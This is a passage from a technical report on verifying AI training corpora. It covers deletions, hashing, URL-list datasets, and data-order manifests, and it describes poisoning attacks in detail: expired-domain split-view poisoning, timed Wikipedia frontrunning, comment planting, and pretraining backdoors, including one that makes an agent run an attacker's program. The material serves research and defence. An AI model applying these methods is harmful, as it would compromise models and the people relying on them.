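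Deleting material from a corpus does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. If a developer cleans a corpus and then links the old model to the cleaned version, the documentation becomes false, because the model was trained on material missing from the published corpus. The same mismatch would appear if the developer had secretly added training data. The model's page has to keep naming the original version, even when nobody can download it.

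### What to keep when a document goes

The least demanding remedy is to delete the text and keep its hash, which takes almost no storage. If the publisher of the eight-document Merkle tree has to delete D6 but keeps h6 in the manifest, a reader can hash the other seven documents, combine those hashes with h6 and recompute the original root. A match confirms that the seven documents are unchanged.

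The hash of a deleted document can reveal its text if the text is short or predictable. If a deleted record consisted of a known person's name and a ten-digit phone number, someone could hash all ten billion possibilities in seconds and see which one matched. Whether such a hash is personal data under EU law probably depends on how easily someone could link it to a person. The publisher can prevent guessing by attaching a long random number to each document before hashing it, then deleting the number if the document is deleted. The numbers must be attached at the first release, and this does not protect against anyone who saved a number before it was deleted.

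A kept hash also doesn't explain why the document went. For that, the publisher could sign a deletion list that gives each document's hash, the date and the general reason, and enter it in a public log. With the lattice hash that Gan and Ghodsi use, a reader could check the new version against the old one by subtraction:

LtHash(new) = LtHash(old) − Σ h(deleted) mod q

The reader needs the hashes of the deleted documents but not their text. Those hashes must come from a manifest published before the deletion. Otherwise the publisher could release any corpus as the new version, calculate the number that balances the equation, and present it as the hash of a deleted document.

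Anyone who kept the old corpus can also use a detailed list of deletions to find the sensitive material. LAION's padding reduces that risk but removes millions of harmless entries, so it would work poorly for a corpus meant to document what a model was trained on.

The third remedy is to deposit the original with an archive that admits only approved researchers. Storage is a minor obstacle, since all six versions of Dolma together take up about 25 TB. The University of Washington's *olmo-mix-1124 Dataset* page describes a similar arrangement, in which a copy of the OLMo 2 pretraining corpus is available only on one of the university's computing clusters. An archive could publish the hash of what it received, so that outsiders know it holds the right version, and then run checks for them, though they would have to trust its answers. An archive might be allowed to keep copyrighted books for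 research, but it could not keep illegal images, and a person's right to have their data erased may apply to the archive too.

Outsiders can also make their own records of a corpus before any documents are removed. HCAI-Lab, a research group that traces what Olmo 3 learned back to specific training text, has published a list of the documents in the 6-trillion-token mix. If the list includes hashes, it could help reveal later changes that Ai2 did not announce.

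### Checking a model after a deletion

If the publisher has kept the hashes of the deleted documents, a reader can confirm that the rest of the corpus is intact, but has to treat each deleted document as unknown. A dishonest developer could use each deletion to hide a document, for instance by reporting leaked test questions as a privacy removal.

The training order is more easily disrupted, because removing one document shifts every later sequence boundary in that file. It can also change the total number of sequences, which a shuffling formula such as Marin's first one depends on. The publisher can avoid both problems by recording each deleted document's length in tokens and leaving a blank of the same length. Deleting a short document then leaves only the one or two sequences that contained it incomplete, and the others keep their places.

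Repeating part of the training is harder still, because a verifier needs the whole batch to recompute a step. If the publisher deleted 2,236 short documents scattered at random through the smaller Olmo 3 model's mix, each used once, the deletions would affect at most about 0.3% of its 1.4 million steps. But a verifier who starts from a saved checkpoint has to run every step up to the next checkpoint. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, only about a fifth of the roughly 1,400 stretches between them would contain no deleted document. If the deleted material made up an eighth of a well-shuffled corpus, as Books3 did of the Pile, practically every batch of 512 sequences would contain some of it, and a verifier without an archived copy could not repeat a single step.

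If documents were deleted from the corpus, statistical tests on the remaining ones would still work. The public could no longer test whether the model had learned from the deleted documents, but an author who had kept a deleted manuscript could still run the test on it.

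## Datasets distributed as lists of web addresses

Some publishers release a dataset only as a list of web addresses, and anyone who wants the data has to download it from the original websites. The owners of those websites can then change the dataset without telling anyone, whereas a publisher who releases the data as files decides when it changes. LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, lists 408 million images on 5.6 million domains.

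Most of these lists pair the web addresses of images with captions. Developers use them to train models that connect images with language, including image generators. Some text corpora are now distributed as lists of web addresses too.

### Why publishers leave out the images

The 2022 paper *LAION-5B* describes how LAION built its list. Its software extracted each image's address and alt text (the description a browser can show in place of a picture) from Common Crawl's pages. It then compared each image with its text using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both into lists of numbers. LAION kept an English pair if the cosine similarity of its two lists was above 0.28 (the value is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones). Each row of the published dataset has an address, a caption, the image's dimensions and a few automatically computed scores.

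LAION did not save the images and does not own the copyright in them. In its datasheet, LAION says it does not offer an archive because of the images' total size, and warns that it cannot guarantee they will stay online. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, put that size at several hundred terabytes and give privacy and copyright as further reasons for publishing lists.

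A list also lets people withdraw their pictures, at least in theory. Once an owner deletes an image from a website, nobody else can download it through LAION-5B. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, object that people must first find out that they are in the dataset. They mention someone who found their medical records there and asked for them to be removed. A LAION author replied that the website hosting the records was responsible.

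The obstacle to publishing full text datasets is mainly legal. For *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 122 million documents from German university websites but released only an index of addresses and descriptions. EU copyright law has exceptions for text mining, but it is much less clear whether a research group may keep and republish the resulting corpus.

### How one list becomes many datasets

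Two people who download the same list at different times will get different images. Even on the same day, their results depend on the software's settings. CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from a project called DataComp, comes with a download script that blurs faces unless the user turns this off, so two users who receive identical files could end up with different pixels.

Some downloaders also discard images. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) kept only images at least 256 pixels on the shorter side, which removed 35% of the DataComp addresses it tried, more than failed downloads did. Downloaders also differ in how they treat robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a website. The tool for RefinedGAW obeys each site's current file, while the usual CommonPool downloader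 ignores site-wide files.

*Theia* (2026) shows how a dataset can keep its size while its contents change. The project needed exactly 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a list of web addresses for disaster photographs, so its software drew another address whenever a download failed permanently. Anyone who repeated this a year later would also get 100,000 images, but some would be different, and counting the images would not reveal this.

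### How many addresses still work

The web itself causes two kinds of loss: link rot, where an address no longer works, and content drift, where it still works but returns different content. Link rot is easier to measure because the downloader gets an error. Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein (2023), in *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets*, checked 24 datasets with over 270 million addresses in total and found that over 20% of the content was gone. More recent measurements of large lists show similar losses, except for RefinedGAW, where the losses are far worse.

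| Addresses tried | When | Failed downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 multimedia datasets (Lakic and colleagues) | Published 2023 | Over 20% |
| 12.8 million from CommonPool (Hong and colleagues) | April 2025 | 21.4% |
| 371.8 million from DataComp (Oh and colleagues) | April 2026 | 23.9% |
| 10,000 web pages from RefinedGAW (Idahl and colleagues) | August 2026 | 64% |
| 10,000 PDFs from RefinedGAW (Idahl and colleagues) | August 2026 | 60% |

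The age of the pages explains part of the gap. RefinedGAW covers crawls from 2012 to 2025, and only 19% of its web pages from February 2013 could still be downloaded, compared with 75% of the newest pages, which were crawled in June 2025, 14 months before the download attempt.

Many downloads fail because websites block them. Current robots.txt rules blocked 21% of RefinedGAW's web pages, and 25% were missing. In the DataComp download, servers refused access to 6.5% of the addresses and reported 6.4% as not found. The refused images may still be online, and someone on another network might be able to download them. "Link rot" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what these studies count, since a dataset can also shrink when website owners become warier of crawlers.

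The counts also miss some losses because some servers send status code 200, which means success, with an error message or an empty page. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) tested 7,293 web pages and found no usable content in 20.9% of those that returned 200. Image downloads have the same problem, and *Theia*'s software had to guard against error pages saved as image files.

### How many images have changed

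Content drift is harder to measure than link rot because it requires a record of the original. For Conceptual Captions 3M, a Google dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, Carlini and colleagues had access to a copy downloaded in 2018. When they downloaded the same addresses in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the hash of the original file. The other 1.8 million had changed. Counting only dead links would have given a loss of 12%, although two-thirds of the original files were no longer available at their addresses.

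Most of the changes were probably harmless. Websites often recompress their images, resize them or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. Among the domains with more than ten images in the dataset, the team found only one that had a new owner and now served visibly different images. It returned an advertisement for every image request.

The team also looked at LAION-400M, for which nobody had saved the original images. LAION had kept their CLIP embeddings, so the team downloaded the images in April and August 2022, computed new embeddings, and counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99. By this measure, 175 million images had changed by April, five months after the release the team used as its baseline, and 183 million by August.

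The first figure, 175 million images, is about 43% of the dataset, but it probably overstates how fast the web changes. If websites had altered that many images in five months, the next four months should have added many more than 8 million. A one-off difference, perhaps in how LAION and the later team resized the images before running CLIP, could explain much of the first count. A threshold of 0.99 is strict enough to pick up such differences, and nobody can distinguish them from real changes without the original files.

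### Three things a hash can cover

A list can include a hash for every row, but how useful the hashes are depends on what the publisher hashed. LAION released a version of LAION-5B with hashes of each row's address and caption. These help people match rows between copies of the list, but they don't cover the picture itself, so a row's hash stays the same if the website's owner puts a different picture at that address.

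The publisher has to hash the image file to detect the swap. Carlini and colleagues persuaded the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, to publish SHA-256 hashes of the images. They also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, that checks each file and discards any that doesn't match. For Conceptual Captions 3M, this check would discard 1.8 million (62%) of the 2.9 million images still online. Most of these are presumably the right picture saved as a different file.

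A perceptual hash is meant to identify an image even after it has been resized or recompressed. One common version, pHash, shrinks the image to a small grey square and measures its broad patterns of light and dark. It records each of 64 measurements as a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is above or below the median. Resizing and recompression change few of these bits, so the checker accepts any image whose hash is close enough to the original's. COYO-700M, another large image-text list, includes such hashes.

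The tolerance of perceptual hashes is also a weakness, because many different images share the same broad patterns. An attacker can adjust the pixels of a harmful image until its hash matches the one on the list.

| What the publisher hashed | Same picture, resized | Different picture | Picture altered to fool the hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address and caption | Match | Match | Match |
| Broad visual patterns | Usually a match | Usually no match | Match |
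| Exact image file | No match | No match | No match |

The two image hashes work well together. If the exact hash doesn't match but the perceptual one does, the file is probably a new version of the same picture. A perceptual match should be enough for someone studying what a model was trained on, but not for someone worried about planted images.

LAION gathered LAION-5B between September 2021 and January 2022 but computed its image hashes in early 2023. If an image changed in between, its hash is of the replacement. Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, came out in August 2022, before the hashes existed. A match today shows that an image is the same as in early 2023, which is only indirect evidence of what the model's developers downloaded.

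### Archives, pointers and copies

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores old versions of web pages. Alam and Graham, in *Lost, but Preserved* (2025), looked up 5.4 million addresses that the Pew Research Center had collected for a study of link rot. About 26% of the addresses were dead, but the archive had copies for 16% of the total, so about 10% were lost.

Those figures are for web pages, and they slightly overstate the archive's coverage. According to the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), the Wayback Machine now takes in recent Common Crawl data, from which Pew drew much of its sample. The archive therefore appears to have copies of almost all recent pages. Of the general web pages from 2013, 38% were dead, and the archive had copies of well under half of those. The study also relied on status codes, so some of the copies may be of error pages.

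Archived copies are much rarer for images. Hong and colleagues looked up 1,000 of the CommonPool image addresses that had failed and found archive records for 21.3%. If that rate held for all the failed addresses and every record contained the right image, the share of CommonPool still collectable would rise only from about 79% to 83%. An archived copy may also date from before or after the dataset's makers saw the image. A hash of the original file would show whether the two match.

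For text, pointers into Common Crawl work better than live addresses. Common Crawl stores the pages it downloads in large files, and its index gives the file, position, length and SHA-1 hash for each page. A publisher who records these details lets readers fetch the same bytes years later, as long as Common Crawl keeps the file. Readers must then extract the text in the same way, which is not always possible. When Idahl and colleagues downloaded PDFs identical to the archived files, only 36% produced the same text as before. Their software uses a neural network to read the pages, and its output can vary with the hardware.

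Pointers into Common Crawl cannot restore most images, because the crawl mainly stores the pages' code. A reader could at least use them to confirm that a caption and an image address once appeared together. But *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) explains that the usual extraction ignores the address of the page where an image appeared, so the reader would have to search the crawl for it.

The most reliable fix is for the maintainers to distribute the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers can do this because they understand all the images to be in the public domain. If they have to replace an image, they choose a similar one from about 25 million others, so they still need version numbers and hashes. For copyrighted material, the law may allow only restricted access. Idahl and colleagues may let named researchers use their full text for a limited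 time to repeat a study, but those researchers may not pass it on. Storing copies also weakens the one privacy advantage of a list, because deleting an image from its website no longer removes it from the dataset.

### Checking a model after its images are gone

Suppose a developer trained a model on LAION-400M in 2022 and then deleted the images. An outsider can still confirm which list the developer named, and can read every caption because the list includes them. The outsider can also collect the images that still match their published hashes and test for signs that the model was trained on them. But the surviving images are not a random sample. In RefinedGAW, newer documents and those with higher quality scores were more likely to survive, so a test on the surviving images could be misleading about the rest.

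A checker cannot repeat even part of the training, because the original batches can't be reassembled. LAION's own CLIP models used batches of about 32,768 image-text pairs or more. Even if 99.9% of the images had survived unchanged, the chance that a random batch of 32,768 was complete would be less than one in a trillion.

A dishonest developer can blame any omission on a dead link, just as on a deletion, and can claim that a substituted picture was what the website returned that day. An outsider with only the list cannot disprove either claim.

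Developers could prevent much of this by hashing every image as it arrives and publishing a manifest of the rows they received, with the download dates and settings. For all 5.8 billion rows of LAION-5B, the SHA-256 values would take about 186 GB, a tiny fraction of the space the images need. If the developer logged the manifest before training, an outsider could later check against it any image that turned up in an archive or on its owner's computer. The outsider would still have to trust the developer's record of what the websites sent, unless someone else had downloaded the same files at about the same time.

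## Split-view and frontrunning poisoning

An honest developer can publish a corpus with correct hashes and still pass on material that a stranger planted to change how models behave. Planting such material is called poisoning. Much of the earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues described two ways that someone with little money and no inside access could get altered data into a popular dataset.

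Split-view poisoning works on datasets that are lists of web addresses. The attacker gains control of an address after the maintainers have listed it, and changes what it returns. People who download the dataset trust that each address still returns what the maintainers saw, but a list of addresses alone doesn't guarantee this.

Frontrunning poisoning targets snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attacker makes a harmful edit shortly before the snapshot, which then contains the edit even though volunteers may undo it on the site within minutes. People who train on snapshots trust the site's moderators to have removed vandalism, but the moderators haven't had time to remove edits made just before the copy.

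### What $60 would have bought

If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone else can register it and decide what its old image addresses return. The team used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found nothing. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, excluding those held by resellers.

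| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
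| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |

Older datasets were generally more exposed. Even 0.05% of LAION-400M is about 200,000 images. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M (roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images) for a year would have cost $60.

COYO-700M came out while the team was writing the paper, so they tested it on the day of its release. For $1,000, an attacker could already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of the dataset. The maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the list, and some of the earliest domains on it had expired before the release.

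### Who was still downloading

An altered image does harm only if somebody downloads it afterwards. To find out whether people were still downloading the images, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests to those domains for a year, answering every image request with "not found".

The team's six domains received about 15 million requests a month, and the team had to separate dataset downloads from ordinary web crawlers. They counted an IP address as downloading a dataset if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, including some from each domain, and if at least half of its requests to the domains were for images in the dataset. For Conceptual Captions 3M, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 addresses a month to 64. Many of the remaining addresses requested the images in the order of the published list. That order is random,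 so they were very likely downloading the dataset.

By this count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number is probably higher, because the rules don't count downloads spread over several machines. The largest lists had fewer complete downloads than the small ones, apparently because people mostly use subsets of the large lists.

The attack had been possible for years, so the team also looked for signs that someone had already used it. They searched for domains that had new owners and different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found only the advertiser already mentioned. Exact hashes flagged two more domains, but these still belonged to their original owners, who had let a registration lapse and had re-encoded their images. In LAION-400M, more than 4 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image, too many to examine.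 The team sampled a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

This is decent evidence against a large, lasting attack on those two datasets. It would not reveal an attacker who restored the original pictures before the team looked, or one who controlled a few domains outside the sample.

### A test on LAION-400M

In earlier experiments, the attacker poisoned models trained on about 3 million images and could write the captions. Someone who buys expired domains cannot change the captions already on the list, and the dataset is over a hundred times larger. To test whether poisoning would still work, the team changed their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an OpenCLIP model (an open version of CLIP) on it.

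"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tests two attacks. The first took ten kinds of object, such as apples, and for each one replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions mentioned the object with a single unrelated image, so that the trained model would label that image as the object. This worked for 60% of the targets. The second put each of ten harmless images under 1,000 captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, so that Stable Diffusion's safety filter would flag the images. The paper's main text gives a success rate above 90%, and its appendix gives 90%. The domains needed for each attack would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

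A thousand altered images per target is 0.00025% of LAION-400M. The team trained one model on all twenty targets at once, so the dataset contained up to 20,000 altered images, or about 0.005%. The result shows that fixed captions don't protect a dataset of this size, but the success rates are rough because they come from a single training run with twenty targets.

### Why Wikipedia's snapshots were predictable

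Wikipedia asks people not to crawl its live pages and instead publishes complete copies, known as dumps. Language model developers rely heavily on these dumps. English Wikipedia made up over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early model, and 1.5% of the Pile dataset.

Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random moment rarely ends up in a dump. The danger is that an attacker can predict when an article will be copied and edit it just before. At the time of the study, Wikipedia started a dump of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs each copied a share of the articles in order of ID number, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the start time and progress of each run. Because the pace hardly varied between runs, the team could predict when most articles would be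 copied to within about half an hour.

They then measured how long harmful edits last by collecting every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and picking out those whose comments marked them as reversions. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. Allowing for uncertainty about when past dumps had reached each article, the team estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the dump reaching the article on average, so many edits should survive.

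### Where the 6.5% comes from

An edit can fail to enter the snapshot in two ways. It can come too late, after the program has copied the article, or so early that an editor undoes it first. The team estimated the share of edits that would avoid both:

share = (1/*N*) Σ *cᵢ* (1 − *rᵢ*)

*N* is the number of articles. For article *i*, *cᵢ* is 1 if the edit is in time for the copy and 0 if it is late, and *rᵢ* is the probability that someone undoes the edit before the copy. At the best timing, the share was 6.5%.

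The gap between 32% and 6.5% comes largely from conservative assumptions. The team knew only a range of times within which the program must have copied each article, so they counted an edit only if it was made before the range began and was not reverted until after the range ended. They also assumed one attempt per article. However, they chose the best timing with hindsight, which raised the estimate because a real attacker could not quite do this.

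Of 35 other language editions of Wikipedia analyzed the same way, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Estimates of the share that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Small editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so the timing of their snapshots is easier to predict. Models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

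Carlini and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach such rates. Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and blocks vandals' IP addresses, and hundreds of thousands of harmful edits in a single day would attract attention. The team made no edits, so they didn't test those protections. But the estimate matters mainly because it far exceeds what an attacker would need.

The share of a training corpus that this 6.5% of Wikipedia represents is less certain than the literature suggests. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 0.27% of Dolma, which would require Wikipedia to make up about 4% of the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 as 0.067% of documents, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%.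 The first figure counts tokens and the second counts documents, and they cover different versions of Dolma, but this seems unlikely to explain a sixtyfold gap. Even the smaller share would be more than 400,000 articles.

### Hashes stop only one of the attacks

Carlini and colleagues recommend using the exact image hashes described in the previous section to defend against split-view poisoning. The hashes work only if the maintainers compute them before an attacker swaps the image.

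Hashes don't protect against frontrunning, because they only detect changes made after the hash is computed, and the attacker makes the harmful edit before then. If the edit is in the snapshot when Wikimedia computes the hash, everyone who downloads the file and checks it will receive the poison with a valid hash. A later copy without the edit would fail the check.

The snapshot's publisher therefore has to change how it makes the snapshot, for example by copying the articles in random order. An attacker who couldn't predict an article's turn would have to keep the edit in place for the whole run. With an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism and a run of 24 hours, the team estimated this would protect about 90% of articles. The estimate assumes the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit.

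The other option is to copy everything, wait, and then apply corrections that trusted editors have made in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a delay of one day would cut the number that slip through to a fifth. If corrections from any editor were accepted, an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text.

Both percentages describe edits that somebody eventually undid. A false statement that no editor noticed would survive any delay. Attackers could also choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, or write text that looks normal to a person but affects a model.

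Common Crawl is harder to protect than either kind of dataset because it has no moderators whose corrections a publisher could wait for and no trusted original to compare a page with. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and caption only if many unrelated websites have the same pair. That would make an attack more expensive, but it would also discard material that appears in only one place, which is most of what makes a web crawl useful.

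### Who adopted the defences

Users of the six datasets that now publish image hashes can choose whether to check them, and many would rather keep the pictures that a check would discard. PubFig and FaceScrub, two old face datasets, already had hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. The team replied that practically every large dataset of the previous decade lacked that protection, and that three datasets released after the first version of their paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) also came without cryptographic hashes. The reviewers were right that the attack exposes no new weakness in cryptography, but the team's reply seems stronger because a known remedy doesn't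 protect datasets that don't use it.

Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning problem before the paper came out. It has since rebuilt much of its export system, though the reasons on public record are different. In January 2026, Wikimedia ended the mid-month dumps and began publishing a new set of content files, which it described as more stable, under the Wikimedia Phabricator task *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation's download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, now marks the old XML content files as deprecated.

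The new files come from a database rather than a day-long pass through the articles. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes a table of the current version of every page, which Wikimedia's software refreshes daily. This probably makes the 2022 timing estimates useless for the new files, but a malicious edit could still get in if it is live when the software refreshes the table before an export. Neither task describes a random order or a waiting period for corrections.

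A Wikimedia engineer told users that there was no plan to drop the old `pages-articles` dump, which contains the current text of articles and which many tools for extracting Wikipedia's text are built to read. Anyone who builds a corpus from it still depends on the old system. Monthly dumps give an attacker fewer chances to poison one, but a poisoned dump stays the newest version for longer.

Wikimedia also provides a file of SHA-256 values with each of its new exports, where it previously relied on MD5 and SHA-1, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). This makes it easier to confirm that two developers used the same snapshot, but it doesn't protect against frontrunning.

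### How many documents a backdoor needs

When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers usually measured poison as a share of the training data and often assumed 0.1%. For the Olmo 3 mix, that would be nearly 6 billion tokens, which is a lot for an outsider to plant.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly mattered for one simple backdoor. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

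The team measured success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning them took no more documents.

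The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution. The trigger also almost never occurs in clean text, which presumably helps the attacker because the rest of the corpus contains little that would train the model to respond to it differently.

In a second experiment, the team taught a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. When they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

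The experiments do not show that 250 documents can backdoor any model. The pretraining runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, with a few smaller models at half or double that. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 850 tokens per weight. 250 such documents would be about 0.000007% of its training tokens, and nobody has tested whether a model would learn a backdoor at that dilution. Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

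### What survives further training

Follow-up work examined both questions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

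The triggers tested were a string of odd characters and a more ordinary one, a file path containing a particular company's name. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights in the model | Ordinary file path | Odd characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
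| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A backdoor from pretraining can survive clean post-training, and in these experiments it was stronger in larger models. Unpoisoned models never issued the command. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

This attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. A share of 0.1% was around 500,000. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500 for the largest model, using the odd characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents the figure was 0.8%, but each was a single run, so the difference is probably noise. They did not try the ordinary file path as the trigger at these lower levels. Given the low success rates, 250 documents are probably not enough for every kind of backdoor. The number needed seems to depend on the behaviour,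 and perhaps on how much further training follows.

To test an attack subtler than a backdoor, Graf and colleagues planted short question-and-answer texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured which company the model preferred. The bias appeared in models of all sizes after pretraining. After clean post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and a model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. The larger model recovered better, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. A possible reason is that ordinary conversations give a model plenty of training in comparing companies but none in responding to a secret trigger.

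General damage to a model follows another pattern again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed random corruption into the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share, ε:

Δ ≈ *C* ε*ᵃ*

*C* and *a* depended on the model's size and on how long it had trained. The measured values of the exponent *a* were not whole numbers, although a simple argument gives *a* = 2. A small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near the best possible weights, the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare examples with unusually large influence make this argument fail, and they prove that this can happen in a simplified model.

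To degrade a model's general performance, an attacker must poison a meaningful share of its training data, but planting a backdoor may take only a fixed number of documents. A team that watches the overall loss during training might notice the general degradation, but would have little chance of noticing the backdoor.

### Poison without domains or deadlines

An attacker who can add text to ordinary web pages doesn't have to buy domains or time edits. Graf and colleagues used simulations on stored pages, without posting anything, to estimate how often a comment left on a public page would reach a training corpus.

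Of about 182,000 pages in a Common Crawl snapshot, 3.4% had comment sections. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the test comments, and filters like those used for Dolma 3 then let through 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the three rates suggests that an attacker's comment would reach the corpus from about 0.13% of pages. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but the comparison assumes that the attacker tries every page in the crawl. To get 250 documents into a corpus, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages. Automated software could plausibly do this, although many sites would presumably block it.

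Some kinds of poison are lost before training. Advertisements almost never reach the extracted text. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, and in a separate test this removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used but left about two-thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues likewise found that documents stating a rule in plain sentences worked much better than imitation conversations, which are also easier to filter out.

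### A true account of a poisoned corpus

This limits what a binding between a corpus and a model can guarantee. If the published corpus contains the planted documents, every hash matches, the model was trained on exactly the stated data, and a verifier who repeated a training step containing a poisoned document would get the developer's result. These checks are not designed to detect poison that the developer published unknowingly. A hash of the documents also would not reveal an attacker who changed only the order in which they were used in training.

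Publishing the exact corpus still helps once someone discovers a suspicious trigger. Anyone with the corpus can search for the trigger, find the documents the model learned it from, and check which other corpora contain them. For a Wikipedia article, its public edit history would usually show who made the change and how soon an editor removed it.

When the published data is a list of web addresses, that search may be impossible. An attacker who controls a domain can stop returning the altered pictures once a developer has downloaded them. The addresses would then lead to harmless images or to nothing, and only the developer's copy would contain the evidence.

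## Recording the order in which data was read

Two developers can train on different batches even when their copies of the corpus have the same hashes, because the batches also depend on the training software and its settings. To check a run, an outsider therefore also needs a data-order manifest, which records the sequences the model was trained on at each step.

### How one corpus becomes many training runs

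Two runs that share a tokeniser may still fit documents into sequences differently. Suppose each sequence holds 8 tokens and there are three documents, of 5, 6 and 3 tokens. The simplest method in OLMo-core joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences, which gives one full sequence and 6 leftover tokens that the model never reads. A second method keeps documents whole where possible, so it puts the first and third together and pads the second, giving two sequences. A third method gives each document its own sequence, making three. OLMo-core can also block attention between documents in the same sequence, which changes the gradients but not the integers in the batch.

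Most corpora also combine several sources in set proportions. At each draw, NVIDIA's software takes a sequence from whichever source is furthest below its intended share. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, it draws from the first source, the second, the third and then the first again. This method is deterministic, but a small change in the weights can alter later draws, so the rounded percentages in a paper may not reproduce the order.

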